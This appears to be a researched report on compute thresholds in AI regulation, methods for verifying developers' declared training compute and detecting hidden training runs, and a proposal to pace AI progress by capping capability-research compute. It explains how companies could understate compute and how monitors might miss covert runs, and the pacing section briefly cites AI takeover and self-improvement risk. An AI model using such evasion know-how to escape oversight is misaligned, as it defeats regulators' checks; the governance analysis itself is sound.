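**Distillation** means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, and so do Erben and colleagues, because nobody knows how to calculate what share of the teacher's training ends up in the student. A company could therefore train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for internal use, and sell a student whose total is far below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the student for its capabilities, but it would first have to find out about them.

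Casper and colleagues would count the computation used to train a teacher model towards the total for the model trained on its outputs. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so counting each model's computation towards the other's total would include some of it twice.

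Discarded runs are experiments and failed attempts that do not lead directly to the final model. The Commission excludes compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Erben and colleagues agree, arguing that such experiments advance the field more than they improve any one model. Casper and colleagues disagree because developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions help them find it. They concede that basic research is a grey area and want developers to submit an itemised, auditable report explaining what they left out. The Commission's wording leaves it unclear how to treat experiments that an AI system designs and learns from without human help.

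The following imaginary project shows what these differences can amount to. All quantities are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Activity | Compute used | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, including attempts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Generating private, reusable training text | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
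| Training the teacher model | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Discarded runs | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 16.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 16.5 |

The same project is below the European threshold under two of the methods and 65% above it under the third. The gap is much larger than the 30% estimation error that the Commission allows. Counting more of the compute makes the threshold harder to game, but it takes more bookkeeping and depends on judgements about which experiments belonged to which model.

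Counting safety work toward a compute threshold could discourage it. The Commission excludes evaluations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, which do not improve its capabilities. Casper and colleagues would also exempt training that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues would count safety training like any other, because it can also make a model more capable and companies would keep disputing what qualifies as safety training.

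### When the provider has to notify

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will do so. Because companies reserve chips long before they use them, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week period starts when the estimate is made. If it is below, the provider must keep track of its compute throughout the model's development. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider arrived at it.

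Erben and colleagues examined when a company can reasonably be said to know that a training run will cross the compute threshold. Three to twelve months before training, the company has a rough design and a limit on available chips. In the last few weeks, it runs small experiments to predict how the full model will behave. Shortly before training starts, it commits the chips and fixes the plan. They recommend notification at this point, because the estimate is good and the company has not yet used most of the compute. Different passages of the study place this point anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training, which shows how little outsiders know about companies' internal schedules. They also recommend notification when training ends and when the model is final.

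Providers that want to contest the classification must submit their arguments with the notification, when the model may not exist yet. The Commission accepts forecasts of test results for this purpose.

A model can also cross the threshold after its main training run. If pre-training takes 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider adds 10^24 of reinforcement learning six months later, the total reaches 1.02 × 10^25 and the duties begin. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after pre-training starts, even after release, as development of the same model.

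Operations already performed always count towards the total, so a developer cannot reduce it for a few days, as banks do with their balance sheets at quarter-end, and market prices cannot push it over the threshold. But the developer can stop training early. A company planning to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut the training text by 10% and stay below 10^25, probably with little loss of quality. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers towards methods that need less compute, which may be harmless but would make compute a weaker sign of capability. They also point out that some companies may come to train their models continuously, and would then have no single moment of commitment.

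### California's higher line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold as California.

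SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. Those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers and have more duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the duties of both groups. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger) and let employees raise concerns. Large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

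The revenue figure is far easier to check than the compute figure because it covers a fixed year and comes from accounts that the company already needs for its taxes and investors. But revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no products could train the world's most capable model and still have only the lighter duties.

Large developers that fail to publish the required documents, fail to report incidents or make materially false statements about compliance face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million. If a company can save $5 million by falsely declaring that a model's training compute was just under 10^26 operations, a single $1 million penalty does not deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. Deterrence then depends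 on the state finding many separate violations, damage to the company's reputation, or employees reporting the false declaration.

Developers whose models cross California's compute threshold may soon face stricter rules. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under them, the state would set its own baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. These added obligations would give developers more to gain from a compute figure just below the threshold.

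### The dispute over a federal line

Congress had not passed a general AI law by late 2026, though it had several proposals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a framework for such a law in June. In October, the press reported that the company had privately shown a draft bill to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent evaluation of frontier models and let a federal judge block a model that poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. It would also override some state laws, including parts of California's.

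The draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized this threshold on X. In his post, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He criticized the threshold again on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

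A rough calculation supports part of his case. At 45% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.2 million chip-hours on H100s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $12 million, which many start-ups could afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $125 million. Because chips improve each year, more companies will be able to afford runs that reach a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

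However, Anthropic's June framework combined its compute condition with financial ones. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. A start-up with a $12 million training run and $20 million in revenue would not be covered. The research budget condition would also cover a rich laboratory without products, which California's revenue test would place in the lighter category. Sacks's objection applies mainly to start-ups that have grown quite large if the final text of a bill keeps both financial conditions, but it is strong if the text drops them.

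A competing bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, sets much higher financial thresholds for its strictest duties. Its top category requires revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, according to a commentator's newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026). These bills protect small developers by requiring both a large model and a large company, or several measures of company size at once. Casper and colleagues instead recommend that either cost or compute alone trigger the duties, to make evasion harder. A developer can lower its compute by paying people to write training data, or lower its costs by having machines generate it, but doing both is difficult.

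Other critics considered Anthropic's draft too weak. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said that the text translated the framework into legislative language for a small number of offices and that Anthropic would revise parts of it.

#### Anthropic's statement about its own models

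On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it had recommended 10^25 for large developers.

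If he is right, most of these Claude models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, regardless of their capabilities. The European presumption would also not have applied to them if the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025.

His figure is a declared quantity. McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not say which activities Anthropic had counted or how it had made the estimates. On the LessWrong forum page *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) reports a later clarification that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether they also include synthetic data or discarded runs. Another user replied that the word "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more. Since the two standard methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, a model slightly below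 10^26 by one could be above it by the other.

Anthropic also has interests on both sides. A low figure is good publicity because it suggests that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors. But McCandlish said that publishing the information hurt the company competitively, and that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. His statement conflicts with Sacks's figure of 10^27 only if both are about the same models. Sacks was talking about leading models in general, and McCandlish said that he did not know other companies' figures.

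Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the scale of AI training, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. This fits McCandlish's main point that more capable models do not always need more compute. It too is an outsider's estimate, because OpenAI has not published the totals.

Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, published a related comparison on the same day as McCandlish's statement. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use pre-training loss as an industry speed limit. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so lower is better, and developers usually lower it by using more compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models, alongside their scores on a general index of capabilities:

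| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same pre-training loss, but their scores differed by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest pre-training loss of the four models but scored lower than o1 and o3, so a limit on pre-training loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan attributes such differences to large-scale reinforcement learning, which raises capabilities without changing the pre-training loss.

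A threshold on total training compute is less exposed to this problem than a limit on pre-training, because it also counts reinforcement learning. It still misses improvements that need little compute, such as better data or algorithms. Lowering the federal threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would also cover some models that became capable this way, but Congress cannot know how many without compute totals from Anthropic or its competitors.

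## Measuring AI compute from outside the developer

A regulator that wants to know a model's training compute has to ask the company that trained it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

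A company can break a compute rule by declaring too low a figure for a run or by not declaring the run at all. In the first case, the regulator knows which run to examine. In the second, it has to account for every large group of AI chips that could have been used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides this second task into checking what the known data centres are doing and making sure that there are no hidden ones.

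### Comparing two estimates of the same run

The easiest check uses information the regulator can already demand. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's training compute, training time, design and energy consumption, and the European Commission may ask for these documents. The Commission can then calculate the total with both the hardware-based and the architecture-based formulas and compare the results.

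Erben and colleagues also suggest measuring energy use. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, so a 30-day run there uses about 7.2 gigawatt-hours. A regulator can estimate the chip-hours from that figure but not the utilisation, which in the earlier example determined whether the same chips running for the same month came out above or below 10^25. The regulator could still tell from the energy use that a declaration of 10^24 was too low.

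Two honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2, so Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of a violation only if it exceeded a factor of 10. They also concede that the method can't detect fraud, because every input comes from the same company. A developer that understated its tokens and its chip-hours by the same proportion would produce two estimates that agree. The method can catch an honest mistake, like the formula error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, if it affects only one of the calculations.

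A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, since models trained with more compute generally predict text better. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold. The check has become weak because a higher score need not mean more pre-training, as the comparison of OpenAI's models showed. For the same reason, a regulator could not use test scores to check Anthropic's low compute figures.

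### Records that cloud companies already hold

Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record chip-hours for billing. Regulators could use these records to check the compute that developers declare, as tax authorities use employers' reports to check declared income. Ansari rates the records as usable now.

A cloud company's records set an upper limit on a customer's training compute. A customer that rented 1,500 H100s for 30 days could not have performed more than about 7.7 × 10^24 operations on them, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. The cloud company could therefore confirm that the run was below the European threshold without seeing any code. For a customer with 10,000 chips, the upper limit is above the threshold, so the regulator needs to know what the chips were doing. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with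 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power and network traffic, but nobody had systematically tested it against customers who were trying to hide their work.

The comparison with employers holds only if the cloud company is independent of the developer. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other cloud companies have invested heavily in their customers. If a developer rents from several companies, each can measure only part of the total compute, much as no single venue could calculate a share's dark-trading ratio. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments to cooperate.

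Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company to send the records as proof of compliance. This should appeal most to honest developers well below the threshold, because they would have little to lose by proving compliance. If most of them took part, the regulator would know to look first at developers that refused.

### Re-running part of a declared job

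A stronger check repeats some of the training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. It also logs the data, settings and random numbers used between one checkpoint and the next.
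2. The verifier picks some of these intervals.
3. A data centre that both sides trust loads the checkpoint at the start of an interval, repeats the logged training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
4. If the two match, the verifier knows that the declared training would produce that part of the model, and can count the operations it needed.

The developer can't simply leave a stretch of training out of the log, because the logged training would not lead from the checkpoint before the gap to the one after it.

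Checking randomly chosen intervals of a log keeps the cost down, as in Townsend's model of audits. If 50 of a log's 1,000 intervals are false, re-running 60 picked at random gives a 95% chance of hitting at least one false interval and takes 6% of the original compute. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $12 million in rented chips, the check would cost around $0.7 million.

Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits, so an honest repeat of a computation may not match exactly. The verifier can accept small differences, as with a guard band, or both sides can use software that makes every repeat identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) takes the second approach for inference, which is answering users' requests. It estimates that re-running a random sample of 50 batches would take about a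 hundred-thousandth of a day's compute at the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. With 500 batches of much longer texts, the share rises to about 0.16%. Developers use many of their chips for inference, so a regulator looking for hidden training has to confirm that those chips were really answering requests.

Re-running does not determine which activities the legal rules count toward the total. For example, a log of the training steps leaves out the compute used earlier to generate synthetic data, which the developer would have to log separately.

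### Accounting for a whole data centre

Checking a declared training run does not show how the rest of the data centre is being used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its own data centre for inference and 20% for training, when the entire facility is being used for one large training run.

The answer that Scher and Thiergart describe is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, the verifier confirms as much of the register as it can, and they compare the confirmed total with what the chips could have done:

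unexplained compute = capacity − verified uses.

If the unexplained amount is smaller than the threshold, no undeclared run above the threshold can have taken place there.

The verifier must confirm more of the register when the threshold is lower. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 60% of their peak speed, the top of the usual range, performs about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier has to confirm about half of the chips' time. For 10^25 FLOP it has to confirm about 95%, and for 10^24 about 99.5%. In a data centre ten times as large, the share of chip time left unexplained would have to be ten times smaller for the same threshold.

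Declared and measured compute may also count different things. To adjust a model's parameters during training, a chip needs the intermediate results from the model's prediction. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them when needed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration is honest because the model required only 10^25 operations, and the rest were recalculations to save memory.

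The formula counts six operations per parameter and token, and repeating the whole prediction step once adds two, or a third. The 50% in the example is therefore on the high side, but even a third matters. After three honestly declared runs like the one in the example, the chips have done 1.5 × 10^25 operations that are not accounted for in the register, more than the European threshold. The verifier can't tell from the totals whether these operations went into recomputation or another model. It would have to estimate how much duplication each job should involve, and Baker and colleagues list this kind of workload modelling among the unsolved research problems.

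One way round the problem is to make large training runs impossible on some of the chips. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing those chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips can still answer text requests, but they can't exchange data fast enough to train a very large model together. Inspectors can check the network equipment without seeing any code, and they don't need to know how many operations each job took. But slow connections might also obstruct legitimate services that handle images or video, and researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

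Inspectors could also sample the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips keep occasional snapshots of what they are computing, and that inspectors check whether the snapshots match declared runs. If 1% of the chips hold a snapshot from an undeclared run, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including one of them. If the share is 0.1%, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance.

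### Recognising training from electrical signals

The methods described so far need access to logs, code or chips. An electrical sensor needs much less access, and the verifier can own it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They could distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models new to their software.

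Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU doing only its declared work, then flagged any current that looked different. The monitor caught at least 99.9% of the training he tested and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The verifier must be able to trust the reference recording, because a flawed one can make the monitor fail without anyone noticing.

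One false alarm on one chip is little evidence about the true rate. But if that rate held, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine the signals before anyone investigated. Kimpson's models were also tiny, with 168 million parameters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a facility's power draw to study whether a single meter for the whole site could detect training. Training repeats the same step, which gives the power draw a regular pulse that inference lacks.

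A regulator who can recognise the kind of work being done still doesn't know how much of it there was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much hidden computation could have taken place, given a recording of power draw. Such a bound suits compute accounting because the verifier only needs to know that the unexplained computation is below the threshold.

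### Estimating FLOP from the power of two chips

Also in 2026, a researcher tried to estimate the number of operations directly. Two linked Nvidia V100s, chips released in 2017, ran a program that imitates the training of a language model on random text, in 91 configurations that varied the model's size, the length of the texts and other settings. The researcher dropped three configurations that kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time and ran the other 88 ten times each. Separate software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices the program multiplied.

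The estimator could not see the code. It used three signals: the chips' power draw, how often their memory was active, and the traffic between them. The first version was a linear formula:

FLOP ≈ (E − P × t − a × M − b × N) / e,

where E is the energy used above the idle level, P is a fixed overhead in watts and t is the length of the job. M is the data moved to and from memory and N the data moved between the chips, with a and b as the energy cost of moving each unit. The energy left after these deductions should have gone into calculation, and dividing it by e, the energy per operation, gives the total.

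The formula first needs values for P, a, b and e. The researcher fitted these to a random two thirds of the configurations and tested the formula on the held-out third. Across 200 random splits, the median error on the held-out configurations was 15.1%.

A formula with power as its only signal did better, with a median error of 12.9%. Removing only the traffic between the chips left the error at 15.1%, so the memory signal caused the extra error. That signal shows how often the memory is busy, not how much data it moves, and the researcher estimated the data moved by assuming that the memory always ran at full speed. This probably exaggerated the traffic for some jobs, so the formula deducted too much energy. Power already reflects most of what memory and connections are doing, so the extra signals added little information and another source of error. The best estimator was a small neural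 network, which could combine the signals more flexibly. It used all three signals and the length of the job, and had a median error of 10.4%.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a median error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard error of about 15%. The expanded uncertainty is then about 31%, close to the 30% that the European Commission allows developers for their own estimates. An outsider who sees none of the code might therefore be almost as accurate as the law requires the developer to be, at least under the conditions of this test. When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%.

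These conditions were much easier than those in a real data centre. The researcher had run labelled jobs on the same two chips beforehand, so the energy per operation was known. A regulator would need a comparable calibration for every type of chip and every number format. All the jobs used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy. In a real run, thousands of chips share the building's power with cooling and storage, and some wait for data or break down. Random errors would average out over so many chips, but a wrong value for the energy per operation would skew the estimate for every chip in the same direction. The power readings also came from sensors on the chips, so a regulator using them would depend on equipment the developer controls. An outside meter would avoid this, but the experiment did not include one.

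### Chips that nobody has declared

All of this assumes that the verifier knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems: watching the chips in known data centres, making sure that new chips go there, and finding the chips that are already somewhere else. They argue that as the threshold falls, finding those chips is the first of the three to become impossible.

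In the best public count, the research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips untraced. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

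Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling normally seen on much larger buildings. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In the study behind these figures, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but millions of commercial customers that use around 0.1 megawatts.

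The following figures show how long such facilities would take to reach different thresholds if their chips averaged 40% of peak speed:

| Facility | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Mostly |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Rarely |
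| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | No |

Enforcing a treaty limit of 10^27 FLOP only requires finding very large sites. A facility too small for satellites to recognise could finish a 10^25 run within a year, and even a shipping container of hardware could finish a 10^24 run in that time. Existing proposals set thresholds across this range and below it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which include numerical thresholds. The strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, caps runs at 10^24 and requires monitoring from 10^22, which 100 H100s would pass in three days. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a cap of 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, propose a cap of 10^27 and a licence for anything above 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the limits to fall over time, because better algorithms reach dangerous capabilities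 with less compute.

The other two problems depend less on the threshold. Nearly all advanced chips pass through a few companies, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a treaty could require each new chip to be tracked from the factory. Once all new chips were tracked, the hidden stock could no longer grow. Inspectors can also monitor individual chips in a known building and, as a last resort, cut the power.

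The argument is convincing for caps around 10^24, but at 10^27 the order may be different. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the monitoring of known data centres as technically solvable, largely because complete shutdown remains an option. However, the published tests of electrical monitoring cover one or two chips, and governments are unlikely to switch off their data centres whenever a reading is unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which they acknowledge could stop enforcement before the technical limits do. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

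Hidden chips are less of a concern under the AI Act, which applies to models on the European market. If a company concealed a training run but offered the resulting model to customers there, the Commission could still ask how the model was made. It would not have that opportunity if the company kept the model for its own use.

### Secrecy, cost and what is ready

Strong checks tend to require the most sensitive information. A verifier needs the developer's code, data and parameters to repeat a training run in its own data centre, and Scher and Thiergart think that governments may come to guard these as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, whose only output could be whether a declaration was true. It also suggests power meters that detect tampering.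 Because the meters reveal far less about the model, they also provide weaker evidence about the run.

The table lists the main methods with published estimates of when they could be in use. Those of Scher and Thiergart date from 2024.

| Method | What the verifier needs | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Willing employees | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues) |
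| Cloud companies' records | Chip numbers and hours | Now (Ansari) |
| Counting chips on site | Access to the building | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Access to network equipment | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Re-running declared jobs | Code, data and parameters in a trusted data centre | 1 to 5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Counters built into chips | New or modified chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread (Ansari) |

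Counters built into AI hardware would come closest to measuring compute directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts from the model's random starting point to its finished form gives the total without double counting. Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever trust such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

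A domestic regulator can rely on weaker checks. In the earlier example, a detection chance above 40% was enough to deter a provider with a turnover of €100 million from making a false declaration. Three independent checks that each had a 20% chance of exposing the false figure would together have a 49% chance. Cloud records, comparisons of estimates and protected whistleblowers are all available now, although nobody has measured how often any of them would expose a false compute figure. Rival states have no court to collect fines between them, so a treaty needs checks that are much harder to beat, and most of those are still in development.

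## A proposed limit on the share of compute used to improve AI

In 2026, people inside AI companies began to call for ways to slow AI development, which they call pacing. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking their government to support work on tools for pacing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan in September. Its first step was to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*.

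*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making its models more capable. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Under their plan, a company would keep all its chips but use more of them for customers and safety research. The cap would cover all of a company's chip use, whereas the European and Californian compute thresholds concern the training of single models.

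### What the cap would change

Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with two disclosures from an imaginary company, one without pacing and one with it:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the output later helps to train models | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
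| Other R&D, mainly safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Share that improves capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The capabilities share includes the customer traffic that feeds back into training, so it is slightly larger than the R&D figure.

Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the proposal a day later and roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. They write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

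The cap covers experiments as well as large training runs because delaying only the training runs would let researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and progress might jump when the next run went ahead (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The European Commission leaves most experiments out when it counts a model's training compute, so its threshold does little to slow this kind of progress.

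Because the cap is a percentage, the amount of research it permits grows with the company. If the imaginary company doubles its chips every year, 20% of its compute will be as much as 66% was originally after about 21 months. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute instead. A fixed total would not grow with the company, but if it were the same for every company, a small one could still spend all its compute on research.

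### From logs to a published percentage

The first of Dean and Larsen's four steps is a database of every job that runs on the company's chips, with each job measured in GPU-hours (one chip in use for one hour). For a research job, the company records the owner, the code, the data and any other jobs it started. For a customer's request, the company records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the result feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer not to. When staff use a model internally, the record links to any research jobs they launched with it.

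Counting GPU-hours avoids the largest uncertainty in estimates of training compute, which is how close the chips come to their peak speed. A chip uses one GPU-hour per hour whether it runs at 20% or 60% of that speed. But a company that runs its chips closer to peak speed can do more research within the same share.

In the second step, the company converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. Suppose it uses 10,000 newer chips for research and 60,000 H100s for customers. If a newer chip counts as 1.5 H100s, the research share is 20%. The share rises to 25% if it counts as two and 33% if it counts as three. No single ratio is right for every job, because a new chip may speed up some calculations more than others.

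The company then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. The company also estimates its idle compute, such as spare chips, broken equipment and new equipment not yet in use.

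The third step is a public report, perhaps every two weeks, that gives the allocation, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Such projects use 11% of compute in the disclosure with pacing. If one of those 11 percentage points is really capabilities work, a sample of 30 has about a 94% chance of including some of it. But the company writes the descriptions, so a reader may not recognise a misclassified project.

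Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this work into confirming that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as declared and making sure that the company has no other compute. Only the first task is new, because the second requires the same accounting for whole data centres as a check on total training compute.

### Why a share is harder to check than a total

Unlike a model's training compute, the share can rise without any extra work if the company's other compute shrinks. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 for capabilities research, which puts it exactly at a 20% cap. If its lease on 10,000 chips that serve customers runs out, the share rises to 22.2% and the company exceeds the cap, although its research has not changed. This is a passive breach, like those of investment funds.

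Counting idle chips in the total prevents another kind of passive breach, because the share does not change when customers send fewer requests. If the rule left idle chips out, a declared share of 20% would rise to 21.5% when 7% of the chips were idle.

The share also changes from week to week. Take a company that uses 15% of its chips for experiments all year and another 30% for a training run that lasts four weeks. Its share is 45% during the run, but averages about 24% over that quarter and about 17% over the year. This schedule would break a 20% cap measured over a fortnight or a quarter, but not one measured over a year. As with banks' leverage ratios, whoever writes the rule has to choose the averaging period. Fortnightly reports would let a regulator calculate the longer averages.

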